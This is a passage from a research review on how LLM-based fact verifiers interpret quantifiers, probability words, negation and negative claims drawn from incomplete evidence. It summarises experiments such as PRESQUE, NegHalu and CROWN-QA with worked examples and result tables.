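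A verifier can also make the opposite error and reject a claim that misled nobody. If a writer says "Some patients improved" and adds in the next sentence that all of them did, a verifier that extracts only the first sentence and always reads "some" as "not all" would reject it. Chan and colleagues describe a similar risk for strict logic. People who are told that the central bank may raise interest rates readily accept that it may not raise them. That inference is not valid in standard logic, so a verifier that required logical proof would wrongly reject it.

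Strict checking works well when a claim is purely arithmetical. *SoK* cites VeriFin, a system that compares financial claims with filed data and uses a logic solver to check the result. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92.

Whether a language model reads "some" as people do depends partly on how long it thinks. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) told models that a speaker had said "Some boys play" and asked whether they would conclude that the speaker believed that not all boys play. They also tested "or", which people often take to mean "not both". They ran each model with little or no thinking and again with extended thinking. In 30 of 40 open reasoning models, more thinking made the model less likely to draw the usual inference from at least one of the two words. In GPT-5, the share of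 answers that included the inference fell by 21 percentage points for "some" and 19 for "or" between the lowest and highest thinking settings.

Kou and colleagues then stopped the models partway through their reasoning and asked for an answer. The models tended to accept "not all" early on and reject it later. With thinking limited to 128 tokens (short pieces of text), Qwen3-8B drew the inference 37 points more often than without thinking, but with no limit it did so 28 points less often. Thinking made DeepSeek-V4, however, more likely to infer "not all". Thinking also often helped models with inferences that depend on context, such as recognising that "I wore gloves" means no in reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?"

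These results suggest that giving a verifier more time to reason could lead it to pass more sentences that are true but misleading. Kou and colleagues did not test fact-checking, however, and a verifier that has to judge strict truth should read "some" literally. But developers use the label "supported" both to record that a sentence is true and to assure readers that they can safely rely on it.

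### Predicting the percentage behind a word

If readers infer more from a quantifier than its literal meaning, a program might be able to predict what they infer. *Pragmatic Reasoning Unlocks Quantifier Semantics for Foundation Models* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt with language models that are small by today's standards.

They first built a dataset called QuRe from Wikipedia sentences that contain percentages. Annotators replaced a percentage with one of 15 words while changing the meaning as little as possible, so that a neighbourhood that was 4% Hispanic became one with "few" Hispanic residents. The original percentage then served as the correct answer. The dataset has 744 sentences, each with three annotators, whose choices of word agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.37, in a version for more than two judges). "Many" was not among the options. The percentages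 that some of the words replaced had these averages:

| Word | Average percentage |
|---|---|
| few | 7% |
| some | 22% |
| moderate | 37% |
| most | 69% |
| all | 89% |

"Some" stood for a small share on average, although its literal meaning allows anything up to 100%. Annotators also used "all" loosely, choosing it for percentages that averaged 89% even though it is strictly true only at 100%. A verifier that rejects "all" because of a single exception applies a stricter standard than these annotators did.

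Li and colleagues' method, PRESQUE, treats a reader as someone who works backwards from the writer's choice of word. It uses the formula

L(p | q) ∝ S(q | p) × P(p)

where p is a percentage and q is a quantifier. S(q | p) is the probability that a speaker who knows the percentage would choose that quantifier, and P(p) is how probable the percentage seemed beforehand. The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled so that they add up to 1. L(p | q) is then the probability that the listener gives to each percentage after hearing the word.

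A small example shows how the formula produces the inference from "some" to "not all". Suppose the share of patients who improved is 30%, 70% or 100%, and the speaker knows which. The speaker has only the words "some", "most" and "all", and picks at random among those that are literally true:

| Share who improved | Chance of "some" | Chance of "most" | Chance of "all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
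| 70% | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 100% | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A listener who initially considers the three shares equally likely hears "some". The values in that column are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and dividing each by their total of 11/6 gives probabilities of 55% for a share of 30%, 27% for 70%, and 18% for 100%. A literal listener, who only rules out shares that would make the sentence false, would give each of them 33%. The pragmatic listener considers "all improved" less likely because a speaker could have used two other words if it were true. On hearing "most", the pragmatic listener would give 60% to a share of 70% and 40% to a share of 100%, and on hearing "all" would consider only 100% possible.

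Prior expectations matter too. If the listener had been 80% sure that everyone would improve, and had assigned a 10% probability to each of the other shares, hearing "some" would lower that 80% only to 64%. The same sentence can therefore mislead one reader more than another.

PRESQUE replaces the literal truth values in this example with graded scores from a language model trained to judge entailment. The model scores how strongly a sentence such as "30% of apples are red" supports "Some apples are red". For comparison, Li and colleagues used a literal listener, which scores how strongly the quantifier sentence supports the percentage sentence and does not consider what a speaker would say.

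On QuRe, the pragmatic method raised the F1 score, which here measures the overlap between the predicted and correct ranges of percentages, from 21.7 to 26.3 out of 100. Li and colleagues report this as a 20% improvement, but that figure is relative, and the absolute gain is under five points. These scores are for ranges built from the model's five best guesses. With only the single best guess, the score rose from 16.3 to 17.1. The gain was largest, from 18.2 to 25.6, for sentences in which no other words hinted at the number, which makes sense because the choice of quantifier was then the only clue. The results support modelling the speaker, but a method that scores 26 out of 100 is too inaccurate to be used to decide whether a claim passes.

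People did not always prefer the pragmatic range. For "Most owls live in forests", the literal method produced a range of 80–100% and PRESQUE produced 60–100%. Two-thirds of the people who compared them chose the narrower, literal range.

### How newer models use quantifiers

In their experiment with squares and circles, Montero and colleagues found that some models use "most" for smaller shares than people do. They also tested "a few", "some" and "many". Participants and models both chose a word and estimated the share of squares, so the researchers could tell whether a model had misjudged the picture or used the word in an unusual way.

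People ranked the words in the same order, from "a few" through "some" and "many" to "most", in five of the six languages. In the sixth, Catalan, the words for "a few" and "some" covered about the same range. Thinking models, which have extra training in long chains of reasoning, estimated the shares more accurately than instruct models, which lack that training. Thinking models also largely kept the human order, although GLM-4.6V rarely used "many" and preferred "some". Instruct models often lost the order altogether. In English, Gemma 3 did not use "most" for larger shares than "many". In Spanish, half of GPT-4o's uses of "many" were for shares between 10% and 70%.

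A model can rank vague quantity words correctly and still match them to different numbers than people do. In one comparison, the middle half of people's uses of "many" referred to shares of 40–80%, while the middle half of thinking models' uses referred to 30–50%. Models' use of "many" and "some" differed significantly from people's for most combinations of language and model type. An evaluation that only tested whether a model ranks "most" above "many" would miss these differences.

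Models can also treat words as equivalent when people would distinguish them. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) told Claude Haiku 4.5 that architects should spend "slightly" more time on innovation and asked it to set the new percentage. Its typical answer was 50%, the same as for "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly". Ten words produced only five different typical answers. When Tabach supplied the current percentage, that number explained far more of the variation in the answers than the word did. The experiment tested instructions, so it is only indirect evidence about how a model would judge such words in a claim.

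### Probability words

"Likely" and "unlikely" raise the same problem, but for probabilities instead of shares. Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz combined the results of 20 studies in which people had given numbers for 52 such expressions. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) report in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* that the two found broad agreement on most of them. The exception was "possible", which some people placed near 0% and others near 50%.

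The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tried to avoid such differences by publishing definitions. In its 2007 report, "very likely" meant a probability above 90% and "likely" meant one above 66%. In a study published in 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from the report and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. Readers' answers were closer to 50% than the definitions were, even when the readers could look up the definitions in a table. Printing the numerical range next to the word brought the answers closer to the definitions. In 2014, Budescu and colleagues reported the same pattern from 24 countries.

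In these experiments, people still used their own sense of a vague word when its definition was in a separate table. Written guidelines may work better for professional annotators, who have more reason than casual readers to follow them. But the people who later read a verdict will not have seen the guidelines, and they may take "likely" to mean something else.

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether language models share the human meanings of these words. Petridis and colleagues found that models mostly do. They asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions, ten times per expression. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and closely matched their numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other expressions, the models tended to give higher numbers than people. The largest gap was for "possible",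 at about 51 for models and 37 for people.

This upward shift could matter in medical advice. If a model writes that side effects are "unlikely", the word may stand for a higher risk than the patient imagines. Petridis and colleagues also tested consistency by giving each model a number, asking for a word, and later asking what number that word stood for. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the original number. Mistral-7B's was off by 27 points, a larger error than it would have made by answering 50 every time.

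In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion. They had models answer questions and state their confidence in words. For each expression, they then calculated the number that best predicted whether the answers containing it were correct. The table compares their results for GPT-4o on science questions with the numbers that people give for the same expressions.

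| Expression | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

The method gives each expression a number, c, chosen to minimise the total penalty across answers. The penalty is −log c for a correct answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one. If an expression always appears alone, the best c is the share of answers containing it that are correct. If GPT-4o were right in 36 of 100 answers marked "very likely", the best value would be 0.36, even if GPT-4o defined the expression as 90%. Duan and colleagues also pull the values for similarly worded expressions towards each other, because some expressions are rare.

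A value of exactly 0 for "likely" would mean that GPT-4o was never right when it used the word, which is hard to believe. The published values run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, so they may have been rescaled to show relative positions instead of actual success rates. It is still striking that "I think" went with correct answers more reliably than "very likely" did.

The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Petridis and colleagues asked models what the words mean, while Duan and colleagues measured how often models were right when they used them. Both studies tested GPT-4o, so we don't need a difference between models to explain the results. A weather forecaster could likewise define "very likely" as a 90% chance but use it too confidently, so that it rains on only half the days when they call rain very likely.

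To check "The drug is likely to shorten the illness", a verifier should compare the probability that the evidence supports with the probability that readers understand by "likely". The findings of Petridis and colleagues suggest that a large current model could estimate readers' understanding reasonably well. The chatbot's past accuracy when it wrote "likely" is a separate measure, useful for deciding how far to trust its hedges when nobody has checked the evidence. If a verifier took the chatbot's own "very likely" as a sign that the probability was around 85%, it would be relying on the kind of statement that Duan and colleagues found unreliable.

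### Alternatives to a binary verdict

A verifier could report how many readers would accept the claim. Schöller and Franke's experiment with 350 people provides a model for this, since it recorded the percentage who said that "few" or "many" fitted each amount. They assume that each person applies a slightly different threshold, drawn from a normal distribution with mean x and standard deviation σ. The share of people who accept "many" for a count of n is then approximately

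Φ((n + 0.5 − x) ÷ σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. In the hospital example, x was 40 complaints. If σ is 5, about 18% of readers would accept "many complaints" for a count of 35, 54% for 40, and 86% for 45. A binary verifier with its border at 40 would give the last two counts the same verdict, although nearly half of readers would reject the word for one of them.

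Such a figure is only as reliable as the data behind it. Developers cannot survey readers about every claim, so a language model would have to predict the share. The work on quantifiers and probability words shows that models can interpret these words differently from people, so researchers would need to compare the predictions with readers' answers, preferably on the same kinds of text and with the same comparison classes.

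Chan and colleagues propose another kind of score for misleading claims. A language model would list the inferences that readers are likely to draw from a claim, and the verifier would check each one and report the percentage that are true. If all 40 patients in a trial improved, "Some patients improved" might produce two inferences, that at least one patient improved and that at least one did not. Only the first is true, so the score would be 50%. But if the model added the inference that the trial had more than one patient, the score would rise to 67%, even though the sentence would be just as misleading. For most purposes, showing readers the false inference would be more useful than giving them the percentage. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that models may produce irrelevant inferences, and they do not test the method.

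Where the evidence includes a count, a verifier could print it next to the vague word, as in "many complaints (45, when similar hospitals usually receive about 30)". The IPCC experiments suggest that this would help readers, and the verifier would not have to predict what number they would count as "many". It would also show which comparison the verifier had used, so readers could object to it.

The verifier should not replace the label "undetermined" with the percentage of readers who would accept the word "many", because readers can be evenly split over "many" even when the verifier has the complete count. If the verifier has found only half of a hospital's records, for example, it would have to report that separately.

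## "Not": hallucination detection on negated statements

"Many" and "likely" are vague, but "not" has an exact meaning in logic, where "not p" is true exactly when p is false. Negation is also common. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) cites counts showing that it appears in over 28% of sentences in books and over 13% of those in biomedical papers, but only about 9% of those in Wikipedia, the source of many of the claims on which researchers test verifiers.

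### NegHalu

Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, tested whether models can still detect hallucinations when "not" is added to a statement. They built a dataset, NegHalu, from three existing test sets in which a model reads evidence and decides whether a statement contains a hallucination. They had GPT-4o add "not" to each statement so that the correct label flipped. For example, "The Messenger starred Michael Sheen", labelled "hallucinated", became "The Messenger did not star Michael Sheen", labelled "not hallucinated".

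The researchers then ran GPT-4o three more times, at different levels of randomness, to check each item's new wording and label. They kept an item only if both passed in all three runs, which left 1,950 of the original 6,257. They read all of these and corrected 27 that were nonsensical or factually wrong.

They tested four open models, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The table gives their accuracy in per cent on the original statements and then on the negated ones.

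| Model | Question answering | Dialogue | Summaries | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 48.3 → 49.5 | 61.5 → 49.8 | 47.5 → 46.3 | 61.7 → 46.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.5 → 55.3 | 78.3 → 45.0 | 66.0 → 51.8 | 67.9 → 46.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.0 → 52.0 | 70.5 → 51.0 | 59.5 → 51.3 | 64.5 → 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.3 → 27.8 | 74.3 → 51.5 | 56.3 → 46.8 | 58.7 → 50.2 |

Accuracy fell in 15 of the 16 comparisons. Half of the statements in these sets are hallucinated, so a model could score 50% by always giving the same answer, and some models nearly always did. In the first three columns, which cover 1,200 negated statements, Mistral correctly flagged 578 of the 600 false ones but accepted only 39 of the 600 true ones. Even Llama-3, which accepted the most true statements, accepted only 186, so the over-rejection is severe. It is less certain how much of this the "not" caused, because the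 paper's corresponding counts for the original statements don't match its accuracy figures.

The models seem to have rejected negated statements largely regardless of the evidence. They were not simply overlooking the "not". If they had been, they would have given each negated statement the same verdict as the original, and would have been wrong wherever they had been right before. Llama-3's accuracy on question answering would have dropped to 23.5% instead of 55.3%, and Mistral would have passed many of the false negated statements, which it almost never did.

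Prompting helped little. Seo and colleagues gave the models up to four worked examples, including negated ones, and asked them to reason step by step before answering. No model averaged more than 54% on the negated statements in the first three columns in any of these settings. They also tried AlphaEdit, which changes a model's weights to insert facts while disturbing its other knowledge as little as possible. Inserting 1,000 negated facts into Llama-3 slightly improved its verdicts on negated statements but worsened its verdicts on the original biography sentences.

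A further test replaced a tenth of the plain negations with expressions such as "hardly" and "impossible". Llama-3's accuracy on question answering fell by another ten points, to 45.3%. Changing a tenth of the items could directly cause such a large drop only if the model had been right about every changed item before and wrong about every one afterwards, so this result needs replication.

### Does the evidence settle both versions?

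Flipping a label assumes that the evidence settles whether the original statement is true. The evidence for the item about *The Messenger* lists Robert Sheehan and Lily Cole as the film's stars and does not mention Michael Sheen. If that list is complete, it contradicts the original statement and supports the negated one. If it is not, both are undetermined.

Many readers would assume the list is complete, and NegHalu's labels are based on the same assumption, but a strict verifier would not make it. The verifier prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that turns a language model's knowledge into an encyclopedia, includes a rule that evidence can never refute a claim about something it does not mention. Under that rule, neither version would get a firm verdict. A model that treats every unsupported statement as a hallucination would reject both, and one of those rejections would count as an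 error in NegHalu. Some of the measured over-rejection may therefore be due to a difference in standards.

The machine-written negations are also unnatural. People usually deny something when others might otherwise believe it. The question in this item was which male actor starred in the film, and a model might reject "The Messenger did not star Michael Sheen" because it doesn't answer that question. In another item, a speaker says they know little about the football club Bayern Munich except that "they do not play football". Models may do better on negations that writers and chatbots choose themselves.

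Adding "not" to both parts of a two-part statement does not always reverse its truth value. "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and stands 230 metres tall" is false because the height is wrong. "The Eiffel Tower did not open in 1889 and does not stand 230 metres tall" is also false, because the date was right. The correct negation is that the tower either did not open in 1889 or does not stand 230 metres tall. One of NegHalu's biography items says that Admiral Matthew Aylmer did not become a baron in 1782 and did not become a commander-in-chief in 1783. Flipping the original statement's label works here only because both halves of the original were false, as Aylmer died in 1720.

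### What "not" applies to

The scope of "not" is the part of the sentence that it applies to, and it can be ambiguous. "All the trials did not report harms" has two readings:

- No trial reported harms: ∀x (trial(x) → ¬harms(x))
- Not every trial reported harms: ¬∀x (trial(x) → harms(x))

Here ∀x means "for every x", → means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". In the first formula ¬ applies only to the reporting of harms, and in the second it applies to the whole claim about all trials. With ten trials, the readings come apart whenever some but not all of them reported harms:

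| Trials that reported harms | "No trial did" | "Not every trial did" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | True | True |
| 1 to 9 | False | True |
| 10 | False | False |

If a verifier finds that three trials reported harms, it has all the evidence it needs, but its verdict still depends on how it reads the negated claim. It would have to use the surrounding text to choose a reading when it extracts the claim. "The company did not withdraw the drug because of side effects" is worse, since it can mean that the drug is still on sale or that the company withdrew it for some other reason.

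Listeners usually take "I don't think the drug works" to mean that the speaker thinks the drug does not work. Literally, the sentence denies only that the speaker believes the drug works, so it would also be true of somebody who had never heard of the drug. Linguists call this shift of "not" into the second half of the sentence neg-raising. It happens with "think", "believe" and "expect", but not with "say". "The agency did not say the drug was safe" does not mean that the agency said it was unsafe. If minutes read "The committee does not believe the vaccine is safe", most readers would accept the claim that the committee believes the vaccine is unsafe, but the minutes do not entail it, because the committee may have reached no view.

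Two negations cancel each other in logic, so "It is not false that the tower opened in 1889" means that it did. The rule is less reliable when one of the negations is a prefix. "Not incorrect" means correct, because an answer must be one or the other, but someone who is "not unhappy" may not be happy either. A verifier that simplified "Patients were not unhappy with the treatment" to "Patients were happy with the treatment" would be checking a stronger claim than the writer made. Negative prefixes and suffixes are common, and they are also varied, accounting for 167 of the 214 negation expressions that Tan and Blanco collected.

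Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested whether small models can identify the scope of a negation, meaning the words that "not" applies to. After ten examples, Qwen3-4B got the scope right in 76% of sentences when it had to copy out those words, but in 33% when it had to give only the last one. The correct scope is the same in both tasks, so scores like these partly measure how well a model handles the answer format.

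### The consistency test

Negation also provides a way to test a verifier without gold labels. If the evidence entails a claim, it contradicts the claim's negation, and the reverse is also true. If it settles neither, both are undetermined. As long as the evidence does not contradict itself, only three pairs of verdicts are possible:

| "The tower opened in 1889" | "The tower did not open in 1889" |
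|---|---|
| Supported | Contradicted |
| Contradicted | Supported |
| Undetermined | Undetermined |

Any of the other six combinations means at least one verdict is wrong, although the test can't identify which. The second sentence has to negate the whole first sentence. The negation of "All the trials reported harms" is "Not every trial reported harms", so a tester who used "No trial reported harms" would see inconsistencies where there were none.

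A verifier can pass the test and still be wrong, since its verdicts are consistent if it answers "undetermined" every time or gets every pair backwards. The test is also weaker for systems with two labels, which have no separate verdict for undetermined claims. In VeriScore, an undetermined claim and its negation should both fail, so the test reveals an error only when both pass. In NewsBench, both should pass, so the test reveals an error only when both fail.

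In NegHalu, negating a sentence always flips its label, so a consistent model should reject exactly one sentence in each pair. Llama-3 rejected 36% of the original biography sentences and 89% of the negated ones. These shares add up to 125% instead of 100%, so it must have rejected both versions in at least about a quarter of the pairs. Qwen3-4B rejected 89% of the originals and 99% of the negated versions, so it rejected both in at least 88% of the pairs.

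Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, used the same rule to correct a model's answers. Their program queries the model separately about a statement and its negation. If one answer is "unknown", the program prompts the model to reconsider, and if that fails it infers the missing answer from the other. If both remain unknown, it prompts the model with a yes-or-no question about each. If two definite answers conflict, it prompts the model to choose between them.

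On 204 logic problems, this raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 63.7% to 68.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 42.2% to 49.0%. It took four to five calls to the model per problem instead of one, and the researchers did not compare it with a simple majority vote using the same number of calls. But Claude also wrongly gave a firm answer to 21 of the 69 undetermined problems, up from 13. The models saw the problems as logical formulas, in which the scope of "not" is always clear, and could not write out their reasoning. With ordinary sentences, producing the right negation would be an additional problem.

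### Frontier models in 2026

The strongest models can follow a precise definition of "not" without error. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, gave models sets of rules and asked what followed from them under different definitions. Suppose that the rules for diagnosing a machine say that the pump is faulty if the valve is not, and that the valve is faulty if the pump is not. There are two consistent accounts, one with a faulty pump and one with a faulty valve. Four definitions of "not" then treat "The pump is faulty" differently:

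- Credulous reasoning accepts it, because it holds in at least one account.
- Skeptical reasoning does not accept it, because it does not hold in both.
- Well-founded semantics calls it undefined.
- Negation as failure treats a failed attempt to prove something as proof that it is false. Here the attempt never ends, because each rule leads back to the other.

When the prompt stated which definition to use, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly. The three open models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the definition. OpenAI's older o4-mini was nearly perfect except under well-founded semantics, where it scored 81% because it tended to answer "false" instead of "undefined".

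Claude Sonnet 5 did much worse when Yoon, Lim and colleagues asked it questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026). They used only questions that the model had answered correctly without the "not". On average, it repeated the original answer, such as "Madrid", about 40% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so 52% of the time. These questions are strange, however, because almost any other city would be a correct answer, so a person might also assume that the "not" was a slip and say "Madrid".

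Wording had an even larger effect in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026). The researchers gave models statements such as "Savir must be at the party" and asked whether a conclusion was "incorrect" or, in another version, "not correct". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% with "incorrect" to 17.5% with "not correct", and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 78.1% to 20.8%. But "Is it not correct that Savir will probably be there?" can also invite agreement, and a person who agreed would say yes. Sonnet's share of "yes" answers rose from 24% to 85%, which is consistent with it reading the question that way.

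Ambiguity doesn't explain all of the errors. Questions beginning "Is it false that" are clear, but accuracy on them across all 29 models was 58%, compared with 71% for questions beginning "Is it true that". Most of these models were small, and Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could.

For frontier models, the gap has closed on formal problems with a stated definition, but a change in wording or task can still reopen it. None of these three studies tested whether models can check negated claims against documents. The evidence that verifiers over-reject such claims comes from small models, and it is unknown whether the strongest ones share the bias. Developers can avoid one known problem by asking the verifier whether a claim is false rather than "Is it not correct that …?"

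### How people verify negative sentences

Negation slows people down too. In a 1972 experiment, Herbert Clark and William Chase had people compare short sentences with pictures. *Individual Differences in the Verification of Sentence-Picture Relationships* (MacLeod, Hunt and Mathews, 1978) reports a version in which 70 students read "PLUS IS ABOVE STAR" or "PLUS IS NOT ABOVE STAR", looked at a picture of the two symbols, and decided whether the sentence was true.

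People in such experiments confirm a true positive sentence faster than they reject a false one. With negative sentences, the true ones take longer. Clark and Chase, and later Patricia Carpenter and Marcel Just, explained this as a two-step process in which people first compare the picture with the positive part of the sentence, "plus is above star", and then reverse the result if the sentence contains "not".

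| Sentence | Picture | Does the positive part match? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus is above star | Plus on top | Yes | True |
| Plus is above star | Star on top | No | False |
| Plus is not above star | Plus on top | Yes | False, after reversal |
| Plus is not above star | Star on top | No | True, after reversal |

A mismatch and a reversal each take extra time. A true negative sentence involves both, so it should be the slowest of the four.

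The psychologist Peter Wason favoured a different explanation, based on context. People normally use "not" to correct something a listener might believe, and "A robin is not a tree" is hard to process because nobody thinks it is. This would explain why people are slow to process negative sentences without context, but Breheny (2020), in *Verifying negative sentences*, notes that such accounts have not satisfactorily explained why true ones take longer than false ones.

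The two-step account also has limits. MacLeod and colleagues found that it fitted one group of students well and another badly, apparently because the second group pictured the scene instead of working with the words. *Sentence-picture verification models as theories of sentence comprehension* argues that two-step accounts such as Carpenter and Just's describe a representation people build for the matching task, and explain little about how people understand sentences in general.

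People take longest to judge true negative sentences, which are also the ones that NegHalu's models wrongly rejected. But people usually get them right after a short delay, and the models' difficulty may have a different cause.

### What happens inside the models

Two studies from 2026 traced how language models process "not". A model passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between words, and neurons help turn that information into a prediction of the next word.

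Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open models 648 pairs of prompts, one with a negation and one without. The models answered 92–97% of the positive prompts correctly but only 45–58% of the negated ones, with errors such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Yet in at least 95% of the pairs, adding the negation raised the score of the negated prompt's correct answer relative to the wrong one. Seo and colleagues had inferred from models' internals that models treat "not" as just another word instead of a logical operator. The shift in scores suggests that models do process the negation, but often too weakly to change the answer.

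In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, they found that the process runs roughly as follows:

1. In the early layers, attention heads copy information about "not" to the word it negates, such as "gas".
2. In the middle layers, the model builds a representation of "not gas" that promotes words such as "solid". Zhou and colleagues found signs of this in over 80% of examples.
3. The same layers also suppress words related to the negated concept, but more weakly, with signs in just over 30% of examples.
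4. Later layers turn the new representation into an answer.

Other attention heads, in the middle and late layers, work against this process. They respond to the association between "fly" and "bird" and promote "bird" whether or not the sentence contains a negation. When the researchers stopped the later heads from drawing on the rest of the prompt, Llama-3.1's accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to as much as 67.8%.

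Yoon and colleagues examined four open models, mainly Gemma 3-12B, and described the process differently. When a model is asked what is not the capital of Spain, some attention heads retrieve less information about "Madrid", others make the answer more likely to be a city, and certain neurons promote a default city such as "Paris". The model does not use its knowledge that Madrid is the capital to exclude it. The two accounts may differ partly because their prompts leave different numbers of possible answers. Something that is not a gas is probably a solid or a liquid, but thousands of cities are not Madrid.

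This mechanism fails in two situations. If the favourite alternative is the original answer, the neurons promote the word that the model should avoid. If the model is very confident of the original answer, the suppression may be too weak, so models repeat an answer more often when they are surer of it. One head in Gemma reduced its attention to words such as "Spain" from 36% to 9% in successful cases, but only from 38% to 17% in failures.

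Yoon and colleagues then trained Gemma to shift its preferences further when its original answer was more confident. The share of answers it changed rose from 58% to 97% on the kind of question used in training, and from 47% to 85% on five other kinds. With ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, the model changed about as many, but it learned to rely on a few stock alternatives.

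## "None" and "no evidence": when a missing record justifies a negative claim

A verifier can check the claim that the Eiffel Tower did not open in 1889 against one source that gives the opening date. The claim "No paper in this collection mentions solar power" is harder to check. If the collection has 500 papers, one sentence in any of them can refute the claim, but a single passage can support it only if that passage covers the whole collection, as an index does. Without such a passage, the verifier has to check all 500 papers to confirm the claim.

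Search engines are poorly suited to verifying negative claims because they return passages that match a query. A matching passage is evidence for "Some paper mentions solar power." If "No paper mentions solar power" is true, there is no such passage to find, and the verifier gets an empty or irrelevant list of results. It would get the same list if the search had missed a paper that mentions solar power.

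### Open and closed worlds

Database researchers distinguish two ways to treat a statement that is missing from a record. The closed-world assumption treats it as false, so if a railway timetable lists no train at 3:15, there isn't one. The open-world assumption treats it as unknown, so if a short biography of a singer mentions no sister, the singer may still have one.

Many sources are closed for some questions and open for others. A university transcript lists every course a student took there, so it can show that she never took statistics at that university, but not that she never studied it. NegHalu's label for the item about *The Messenger* is based on the assumption that the cast list is closed.

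### A rule for negative answers

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, a different team from the one behind FActScore, built a test of this choice called CROWN-QA. Each item gives a model a question and some evidence that does not contain the thing in question. The model must choose between "certified negative", meaning that the evidence justifies the answer "no", and "unknown". Let S(q) be the scope of the question and S(E) the scope that the evidence describes. The evidence justifies "no" only if it meets both conditions:

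1. It is complete for S(E).
2. S(q) ⊆ S(E), which means that everything the question asks about falls within S(E).

In one example, the question is whether any paper in any track of a fictional conference, MLConf 2024, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The evidence is a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. The example has three versions, which differ only in how they describe the list's source.

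| Source of the list | Complete? | Scope | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 results of a keyword search | No | All tracks | Unknown |
| Official index of the whole conference | Yes | All tracks | Certified negative |
| Official index of the main track | Yes | Main track only | Unknown |

Suppose the list has 20 titles. If it is the index of the whole conference, the model has seen every title. If it is a page of search results, the conference may have hundreds of other papers. If it is the main-track index, a paper in another track could still have the phrase in its title.

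The rule is strict about the search results. A keyword search for the phrase would probably have ranked a matching title near the top, so an empty result is some evidence that no such title exists. If p is the probability beforehand that a matching paper exists, and d is the chance that the search would have shown it, then the probability after an empty search is

p(1 − d) ÷ (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

If p is 50%, an empty result from a search that finds 95% of matching papers lowers the probability to about 5%, while an empty result from one that finds 20% lowers it only to 44%. A verifier given d could reasonably report "probably none" after the better search. CROWN-QA checks only whether the evidence guarantees the answer, which suits questions such as whether a drug label lists a patient's condition as a danger.

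### How three models applied the rule

The synthetic part of the test contains 2,500 matched pairs about academic records, grant eligibility, medical contraindications, legal rules and catalogues. Both members of a pair have the same question and the same listed facts, but only one has evidence that is complete and covers the question. In half of the pairs, the other member's evidence is partial. In the rest, it is complete for the wrong scope, such as an overlapping period, one part of an organisation, another group of people or another attribute.

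A model could do well by looking for the word "complete", so Min and colleagues varied how the text conveys completeness:

- Explicit: the text calls the evidence "the complete list".
- Paraphrased: it uses a phrase such as "the official registry of all X".
- Implicit: only the type of source gives a clue, as with "master index" and "highlights digest".
- Adversarial: the text prominently mentions a complete source, but nothing establishes that the facts shown cover the question.

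The two kinds of error are over-closure, which is answering "no" when the answer is unknown, and under-closure, which is answering "unknown" when the evidence justifies "no". Over-closure accepts too many negative claims, and under-closure rejects too many. Each cell gives the over-closure rate and then the under-closure rate, in per cent.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
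|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 37 / 22 | 41 / 12 | 76 / 1 |
| Rule | 27 / 13 | 13 / 20 | 45 / 5 |
| Rule, with reasoning | 28 / 4 | 12 / 8 | 25 / 5 |
| Rule, "unknown" if in doubt | 13 / 31 | 12 / 22 | 31 / 7 |
| Rule, with a second look | 9 / 42 | 17 / 13 | 52 / 2 |
| Certificate | 20 / 14 | 13 / 11 | 56 / 2 |
| Certificate, with reasoning | 25 / 4 | 18 / 7 | 40 / 2 |

(For a "certificate", the model describes the scope of the question and the coverage of the evidence, then judges whether the one covers the other.)

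Without the rule, all three models tended towards over-closure, and Gemma answered "no" to most of the unknown items. Stating the rule helped, but many other prompt changes reduced one error while increasing the other. A second look made Qwen far too cautious and Haiku slightly less cautious. The best combination was Haiku with the rule and reasoning, which answered both members correctly in 80% of pairs.

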